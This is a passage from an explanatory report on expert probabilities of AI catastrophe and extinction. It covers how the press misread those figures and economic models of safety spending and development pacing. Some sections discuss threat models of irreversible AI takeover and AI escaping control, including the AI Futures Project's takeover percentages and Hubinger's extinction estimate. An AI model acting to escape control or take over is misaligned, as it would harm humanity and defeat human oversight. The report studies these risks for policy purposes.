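LEAP's median for 2030 with no assumption about AI progress was 0.3%, which gives

0.3% × 800 million = 2.4 million.

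The 0.3% estimate implies a lower bound on expected deaths 11 times as high as the 21.5% estimate does, because its death threshold is 800 times as high. One person could consistently believe both that dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing some catastrophe on the Delphi scale and that AI has a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

Nor can anyone add up the 24 Delphi probabilities to find the overall risk from AI. Some of the risks overlap. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

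1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be close to that of the most likely one, about 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for this overall probability, and they warn against taking their results to mean there is a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

### How the press reported the Delphi study

The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), kept the compound definition. It quoted Michael Noetel, one of the lead researchers, describing at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is accurate, but a reader who notices only the first outcome will think the 10% applies to a million deaths alone.

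Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with one-in-five odds that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions", and gave the full definition only later. The opening also described a different event from the one the experts estimated, which was catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities. An AI system could gain such capabilities without doing any harm.

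Two other statements in the article were misleading. Axios reported that five risks stood out with higher probabilities, but the researchers had chosen those five by average severity across all levels of harm. The five included false information, with a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, although AI misalignment had a higher one, about 17%. Axios also implied that its five risks would stay above 10% with mitigations. The study did find five risks that would, but not the same five. Competitive dynamics, for example, fell to 7%.

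CFO Dive, a publication for finance executives, gave a fuller definition in its opening sentence, which included deaths, financial losses and other catastrophic harm. But it put the odds for "rogue or weaponized" AI at 10%, when the study's averages under business as usual were about 17% for misalignment and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

CFO Dive also mentioned the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction from the 2022 tournament and described the new findings as an echo of earlier studies. So did IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which placed the 3% in a wider debate about extreme risks. The 3% was a median for human extinction by 2100, while the 10% in the new findings was a mean for a much broader set of harms by 2030. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that experts had become more worried, though a reader could easily conclude that their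 fears had more than tripled.

Comparing AI with other dangerous technologies, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks, a point IDM repeated. The study's examples of such frameworks are American dam safety guidelines. A dam failure can drown people downstream, so a limit on its probability is partly a limit on deaths. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion may also be intolerable, but dam safety guidelines cannot establish that.

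## From estimates to spending and limits on AI development

A probability of catastrophe affects policy only when someone uses it to decide what to spend, build or forbid. The economist Charles Jones calculated that a 1% risk of extinction could justify spending almost a sixth of national income on AI safety every year for a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that people alive today might gain, on average, from launching superintelligence even if it would probably kill them all. Both used ordinary methods for valuing lives, but they reached different conclusions mainly because they asked different questions and counted different benefits.

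### What a 1% risk of death is worth

Governments often have to decide how much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, for example when they set road safety rules. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to be slightly safer. If people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, which is roughly the figure American agencies use.

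Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies it to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

The $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000, but it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to about 5–10% of income a year.

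Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he admits that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. The $100,000 figure applies only if spending could remove the whole risk. If it could remove only a tenth, a person should pay at most $10,000. Jones therefore needed a model of how much safety spending reduces the risk.

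### Jones's optimality condition

In the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After about ten years, everyone either dies, with probability δ(x), or lives on. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, V is the value of the rest of life, and β makes future benefits count slightly less than present ones. The best choice satisfies

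u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is what they gain by spending that dollar on lowering the risk. As long as the gain is larger, the person should spend more on lowering the risk.

The same condition gives the ratio of safety spending to consumption as a product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with values that he considers cautious:

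0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. This rough version suggests spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

The full model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. Jones assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He cites no data for either value. With a 1% risk over ten years, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even if we give future generations no weight.

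### The input that matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Jones reports most of these results, and the two marked "about" come from solving his equation.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | about 6% |
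| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | about 7% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. In practice, the risk matters most because people disagree about it far more. Jones considers values of a life from $5 million to $15 million, a threefold range, while forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ by many orders of magnitude.

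With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is zero for any ten-year risk below about 0.24%. It is 2.7% of GDP at a risk of 0.3%, 33% at 5%, and about 40% at 10%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03%, which implies spending nothing. The AI experts' median was 1.1%. Spread evenly over the 28 years to 2050, that is about 0.4% per decade, which implies spending almost 6% of GDP.

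The zeros partly reflect the shape of Jones's curve, in which the first dollar spent is not much more effective than later ones. But a government might find a few cheap measures that work unusually well, and these could be worth paying for even if the risk were much lower.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These results depend on the ranges he chose. He drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so almost nine runs in ten had a risk above 0.24%. When he raised the top of the range to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

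Jones's wording became more cautious over time. In January 2025 he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", and in his March 2025 draft that it "could be optimal". In the abstract of his published chapter, he claims that at least 1% of GDP "can be justified" in most of the cases he considered. That is a reasonable summary of the model, but it is of little use to a reader who thinks the risk is far below his range.

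In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but the investment in AI safety is less clearly defined, and many proposed safety measures would also slow AI development. Total investment in AI was then about 1% of American GDP, so spending on AI safety in Jones's baseline would be almost 16 times as much.

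Lashkari also asked about existential catastrophes that don't kill people, such as an extreme concentration of power. Jones cites survey figures that include human disempowerment as a reason to take the risk seriously, but his calculation counts only the value of avoiding deaths. His 1% baseline is well below those figures, so it could still be reasonable if some of the risk they measure is of disempowerment without deaths.

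### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Jones takes AI development as given. In an earlier paper, he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. Bostrom (2026) extends this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation considered by a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

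His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, everyone would die in nine cases out of ten, but the average remaining life would be 140 years instead of 40.

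The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes that a constant share of people die each year before the launch. With an average of 40 years left, that share is 2.5%. If P is the current risk, his assumptions imply that waiting a little longer is worthwhile only if safety research is reducing the risk, per year, by more than

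2.5% × (1 − P) − 0.07%.

The first term covers people who would die during the wait but whom a successful launch would have saved. The small second term is the benefit of living through that year before risking a launch.

| Current risk | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.4 percentage points |

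If the risk is 5%, waiting is justified only if researchers would remove almost half of the danger within a year. At 80%, even slow progress justifies waiting, because most people who died in the meantime would not have survived the launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress.

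The constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. At 2.5%, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year, but actual deaths are 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The rate is lower because much of the world's population is young. At the actual rate, waiting when the risk is 20% is worthwhile if the risk is falling by more than about 0.55 percentage points a year, rather than the 1.9 points required at a 2.5% death rate.

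In Bostrom's model, the best launch date moves later if people care less about the distant future, because most of the extra 1,400 years then count for little. It moves earlier if life after superintelligence would be much better. In many versions of the model, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

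### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. This choice matters more than any of his numbers. Delaying AI would deprive some people alive today of their chance at a very long life, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom notes his 2003 argument that, if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

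Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed the same division in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who exists. Others also count creating additional happy lives as a benefit. Leigh finds it hard to believe that such lives have no value, and notes that people often talk about being good ancestors. Someone who agrees with him cannot use Bostrom's 97% as a limit on acceptable risk.

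Averaging years of life is also controversial. A person might reasonably prefer 40 fairly safe years to a 10% chance of 1,400. Bostrom tests versions of the calculation in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, and reports that high risks are still often acceptable. But unlike a patient who consents to surgery, a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including people who would refuse.

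The basic calculation also assumes that either everyone dies or everyone lives a very long life. It leaves out Carlsmith's peaceful takeovers, in which people survive but lose control, and successful launches whose medical benefits reach only the rich. The figure of 1,400 years is as speculative as any estimate of the danger. A reader who rejects precise probabilities of doom should doubt the benefits Bostrom weighs against them just as much.

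### A legal limit on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In July 2026, as reported in Axios' *First look*, it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The next month, in *How to pace the US frontier*, it described four ways in which the American government could slow development on its own:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced systems more capable
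- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older AI systems, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research
- a limit on the risk that each company creates

In the project's view, the limit on risk would be best if governments could make it work. Outside assessors would have the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a given future period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require it to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster by becoming safer, which it could not do under a fixed limit on computing power.

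The project's worked example begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the limit, the chance falls to about 40% and the United States stays ahead of China. The project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

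Both percentages are probabilities of a takeover, not of mass death. If half of humanity died in a takeover, as Greenblatt guessed, expected deaths would fall from 3 billion to 1.6 billion. Both percentages also apply only once AI has automated coding.

The project divides the 40% among three companies and arrives at roughly 1% a month for each. If all three stayed at that limit for 18 months, the total risk would be

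1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%.

The exponent is 3 companies times 18 months. But a rule that slows development also extends the dangerous period, so a monthly limit controls the total risk only if the number of months is also controlled. If the same work took 30 months, a 1% monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%.

Even the project calls the threshold enormously high. American aviation regulators allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

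The method of combining estimates would also have legal consequences. Suppose four assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and a fifth puts it at 5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.16%, so the company would have to slow down and would have a strong reason to get the fifth assessor removed. If the law used the median, which is 0.2%, the company could continue. The project expects companies to put pressure on assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

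In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), a post on the project's own blog, Alek Westover argues against relying on such judgments yet. He mainly criticises a narrower rule, under which a company must convince auditors that a system is safe before deploying it. He writes that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable system is safe, so commercial pressure would probably decide doubtful cases and companies would continue with official approval. He prefers limits that auditors can check directly, such as caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

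A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the project's view that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks an international agreement. This is consistent with the August proposal, which also began with a pause and treated the limit on risk as needing more preparation.

### How an example became a model input

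In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used the 75% and 40% from the AI Futures Project's example to represent the danger in an economic model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development.

He first set the danger of full-speed development so that the total chance of catastrophe was 75%. He then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause to reduce that chance to 40%. Each year of research would have to multiply the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. His estimate of how quickly scientists learn to make AI safe is therefore based on the project's guess about the effect of a regulation.

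Gan's table of inputs separates borrowed targets, his own assumptions, fitted values and model results. In the notes to the table, he describes the project's figures as judgments that he uses to illustrate a scenario, and he writes elsewhere that they are not estimates of catastrophe risk. He also explains that the project never tied its 40% to a 12-month pause, so this link is his own assumption. But the table gives the monthly productivity of safety research as 0.086116, which a reader without the notes could easily mistake for a measurement.

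He also treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats part of the analysis with 25%, which changes the result. His main example, in which an agreement can last until month 18.9, uses milder risks that he chose separately. With the 75% scenario's risks, an agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to restart development after catching a violation. With the 25% scenario, racing is less dangerous, so the countries would pay less for monitoring and the agreement fails almost immediately.

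Gan's results also raise a problem for the proposal that supplied his numbers. When he ignores foreign competitors, a monthly limit on risk reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When a foreign rival keeps racing, the same limit raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leading country most in the late stages, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up and add its own danger. The AI Futures Project had suggested relaxing the limit if China sped up, which might avoid the worst of this. The 97% is no better founded than the 75% it depends on, but the mechanism matters whatever the exact numbers are.

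Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that a government cannot guarantee both a maximum risk and a maximum delay unless it knows that safety research will progress at some minimum rate. If progress is slower, the government has to break one of the two guarantees.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability, and many economists doubt that anyone can supply one. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks whose odds people can work out.

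The objection is a strong one against Jones's model, which implies spending nothing if the ten-year risk is 0.1% and a third of GDP if it is 5%. If the evidence cannot distinguish between these risks, a finance minister cannot use the model to decide how much to spend, and better statistics on the value of a life would not fix this.

Leigh accepts that uncertainty makes cost-benefit analysis harder, but thinks that abandoning the analysis would leave governments without a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss. He sees uncertainty as a reason to do more, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again, and he warns that estimates of the risk may be too low. They may equally be too high, and money spent on an imaginary danger is not available for hospitals or pandemic preparation.

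Another response is to plan for the worst case. Lashkari suggests replacing Jones's single probability with a set of possible ones and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. If the risk could be either 0.1% or 10%, this means planning for 10% and spending about 40% of GDP. But suppose the risk could also be 10% with no amount of money able to reduce it. That is now the worst case whatever the government does, and the best response to it is to spend nothing. The rule therefore leads to opposite decisions depending on which possibilities are included, and choosing those still requires judgment.

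A more useful approach is to start with a decision and calculate the probability that would justify it. The table uses Jones's model to show the lowest ten-year risk of extinction at which any spending is worthwhile, under different assumptions about how much of the risk money could remove.

| Share of the risk that spending could remove | Lowest risk that justifies spending |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% |
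| 20% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 12% |

A government that spends nothing because the probability is unknown is acting as if the risk were below the figure in the relevant row of the table. Officials who could never choose between 1% and 3% might still agree on whether the risk is above or below 0.24%. As the table also shows, they need to know how effective the spending would be, and forecasters have said much less about that than about the risk itself.

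For a particular programme, the calculation is simpler. Suppose the United States, with about 340 million people, considers a safety programme costing $34 billion, or $100 per person. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of everyone dying by at least 1 in 100,000. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whose work Jones cites, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations. In this example, the lives of people who already exist are valued so highly that a tiny reduction in risk covers the cost. But such a small reduction is very hard to verify, and supporters of almost any programme could claim one.

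Insurers in the United States already have to price terrorism without good data on how often attacks occur. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the American government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still have to guess how likely an AI disaster was, but they could estimate the losses from a specified disaster more reliably.

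RAND's researchers avoided probabilities by asking what would have to be true for AI to cause extinction. A government can try to prevent the conditions they listed without agreeing on how likely extinction is, but the list can't show whether a measure is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. To decide that, officials still have to compare the cost with some estimate of the risk, even if the estimate is only a judgment that the risk exceeds the break-even level.

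## How the public read the numbers in September 2026

In September 2026, an argument that had mostly taken place among researchers and forecasters reached millions of people within days. Its spread began with two posts on the social network X, neither of which reported a study.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Gates

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

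Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his caveat that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

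Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is high even among specialists. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 1.1%. In a world of 8 billion people, a probability of extinction above 10% means more than 800 million expected deaths.

Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

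On 25 September, NBC released excerpts from an interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Scribner reported that Gates called AI "powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths", which would be about an eighth of humanity. Gates added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". He was talking about people with ill intent who use AI, whereas Hubinger feared AI that escapes control. Gates gave no probability, so readers cannot calculate an expected number of deaths from his remark.

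### A belief, a possibility and a survey result

The table sets the three men's statements beside the highest figure from the Delphi study of 272 experts, which appeared in the same coverage.

| Source | Kind of statement | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | What AI developers believe is possible | Everyone dies | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | His own degree of belief | Everyone dies | About September 2036 | Over 10% |
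| Gates | What he thinks AI is powerful enough to do | A billion deaths | None | None |
| Delphi study | Average of 120 experts' judgments | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or other grave harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

A claim that something could happen can be true even if the chance is tiny. Coxon's sentence is also about other people's beliefs, so one could check it by surveying AI developers. That survey would not confirm Hubinger's 10%, which could be a sincere belief and still be far too high or too low. The Delphi figure comes from a study, but the study collected opinions.

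*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) put the Delphi chart under a heading that asked how AI would kill everyone, and listed well-known people's p(doom) figures further down. Scribner warned that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds and that "doom" means different things to different people. Even so, a reader could easily take the 21.5% as research that supported Hubinger, although a catastrophe in the Delphi study need not kill anybody.

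### How the wording changed

Some journalists changed the deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quoted Hubinger correctly but then referred to "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030", which attached Coxon's date to Hubinger's probability. The earlier date raises the yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%. Williamson (2026) moved the deadline later, in an article headlined *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away.

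Others presented a belief as a fact or a possibility as a forecast. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) opened by warning that AI could kill every human being and that "the people building it know it", whereas Coxon had written that they believe it. The headline also called Hubinger a former employee, though he still worked at Anthropic. Scribner's report on Gates opened with the claim that he could see a future where AI wipes out humanity, just above the quotation in which he said that killing everyone would be hard.

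The most common change was to present Hubinger's opinion as a fact about AI. A Sky News report, which the radio station Gaydio republished, opened with "There is a more than 10% chance" and mentioned a top safety researcher only at the end of the sentence. Fox LA's headline gave AI itself an "over 10% chance". The BBC's report, which Nairobi Law Monthly reposted, was more careful and said that Hubinger "believes" the chance is greater than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described the estimate as personal.

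Even careful reports often gave the probability that AI "could" kill all humans, as Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) did. Read literally, that is the probability that AI becomes able to do it. If that probability were 10%, and an AI with that ability had a one in five chance of using it, the probability of extinction would be 2%. Hubinger almost certainly meant the probability that AI does kill all humans, but his wording is easy to misread because "it is >10%" follows a sentence about what AI could do.

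A statement of belief can also end up in a dataset. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor logged the resignation in an AI-generated entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous will now include this warning in the count.

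Polls from that month show widespread concern. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The polls don't show how many people took the 10% for a calculation, and the two posts cannot account for all of the concern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

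### The case against p(doom)

Shendruk, a data journalist, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because it is not based on the kind of data used to forecast the weather or calculate the odds of dying in a plane crash. Shendruk thinks that averaging many such guesses only produces another guess. Shendruk also quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people who forecast extinction from AI have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

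Some of the people who give these numbers also regard them as guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, also calls any figure a wild guess, but he says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is itself a judgment of probability.

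Shendruk is right that the 10% is not a statistic, but the further claim that experts guess no better than the public is too strong, at least for questions with known answers. Participants in the 2022 tournament easily beat members of the public on short-term questions, though nobody knows whether that advantage extends to questions about extinction.

A second complaint is that the numbers carry false authority. Shendruk argues that without data behind a number, readers are relying on the speaker's reputation. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were alarmed, but it wrongly suggests that Hubinger's figure rests on the kind of evidence Boeing would use, such as test flights and engineering models. Axios explained that inside an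 AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Critics also suspected the speakers' motives, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned part of OpenAI. Hubinger remained an Anthropic employee, though admitting that the company has no plan would be unlikely to attract investors.

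Shendruk's last objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. One database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam in which criminals used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. The Quinnipiac poll gives weak evidence against this objection, because most respondents were concerned about human survival but worried much more about people using AI to hurt others.

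Other critics wanted more specific claims. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without giving examples of negligence that anyone could correct. Forlini agreed that Coxon should have provided some. Such examples would help a regulator, but they would be evidence about how companies behave, and estimating a probability of extinction from them would still take many steps.

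Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the event even is. The title comes from Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had also replied to Coxon, and Benthall wonders which outcomes are similar to extinction. He writes risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The exposure is all human life, but "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and virologists have the relevant evidence. Benthall argues that if such a virus is possible, somebody may eventually make it without AI, so governments should invest in public health whatever they think of AI. RAND's researchers gave similar advice after studying extinction scenarios. But AI would still matter if it led to the virus ten years sooner, because vaccines and surveillance might have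 improved in that time.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, reads the posts as a threat. He thinks Hubinger was referring to AI agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools, like those behind several cyberattacks that summer. He says companies could stop building these agents without losing much. That may be good advice, but it doesn't address Hubinger's stated concern, which was future superintelligence. Newport also writes that the researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but nothing in the posts he quotes amounts to that.

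### Belief and silence

The simplest reply to these critics is that Hubinger never claimed to have measured anything. He wrote "I personally think", which is how people report a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is about as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. On this reading, the number is a fair report of Hubinger's confidence, but other people need not adopt it and can ask for his reasons. He gave two, self-improving AI and the lack of an alignment plan, but the BBC noted that he did not explain how AI would attack humanity.

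In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) sees no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. But he thinks researchers can still study how a catastrophe might happen, test parts of the argument and ask experts for judgments, as long as they say which observations would change the forecast.

Silence could also mislead people, because if employees who privately put the risk above 10% said nothing, outsiders would reasonably assume that they saw little danger. Forlini criticised Coxon but concluded that the public needs to hear from credible insiders. Leaving out the number would not make a warning clearer. Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote a few days after Coxon that AI "has the potential to kill us all", which is compatible with a chance of one in a million or of 90%.

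Journalists can avoid most of the misreading with little effort. Davila Montenegro asks editors to keep the word "could", link to the original statement and make clear whether a probability is a personal judgment or comes from a model. The headline "Anthropic safety lead personally puts extinction risk above 10%" is shorter and more accurate than Fox LA's.

### Gowers's eight million lives

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, came to the subject as an outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and was founding an institute for mathematicians to do the same. Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he should be.

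Gowers had always worried more about climate change, and admits he had avoided reading about AI risk. He would feel obliged to act if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He describes the debate as layers of objections and replies, and says his own objections were in the first layer. One was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is that a system can make and carry out harmful plans whether or not it feels anything. He does not try to persuade readers of a particular level of risk, because he is too uncertain himself.

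His essay, published on 16 October, contains one calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". With about 8.3 billion people alive,

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

The arithmetic is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the result would be much smaller and would depend on how high that risk is.

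| Probability of extinction before the work | Share of the risk that 0.1 points would remove | Lives saved if the work removes only a thousandth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 26% | 32,000 |
| 3% (AI experts, by 2100) | 3.3% | 249,000 |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 1% | 830,000 |
| 30% (Gowers's hypothetical) | 0.3% | 2.5 million |

A 0.1-point reduction in p(doom) is worth 8.3 million lives whatever the starting risk, but the starting risk affects whether such a reduction is plausible. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median would have to believe that mathematicians could remove a quarter of all the danger from AI this century.

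Gowers also has to assume that the people the work saves from extinction do not die in a smaller AI disaster instead. If half of them did, the figure would fall to about 4.2 million. He must also assume that the population at the time of the catastrophe would be close to today's, and he gives no weight to later generations. The 0.1 points must be an average that includes the chance of failure. If the institute had a one in a hundred chance of making any difference, it would need to cut the risk by ten points when it succeeded.

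His conclusion that the work is worth doing can hold even if the number is badly wrong. At $10 million per life, a reduction of one in a million would be worth $83 billion, far more than an institute would cost. The conclusion would fail if the work had no effect, or if it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Gowers presents the 0.1% only as a hypothetical, and reports Tsimerman's view that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more in the short term.

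### Laws with and without a probability

The clearest case of a politician relying on Hubinger came a day after the posts, when Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to call for a multinational treaty on AI. Jones cited Hubinger's comments, according to the Sky News report.

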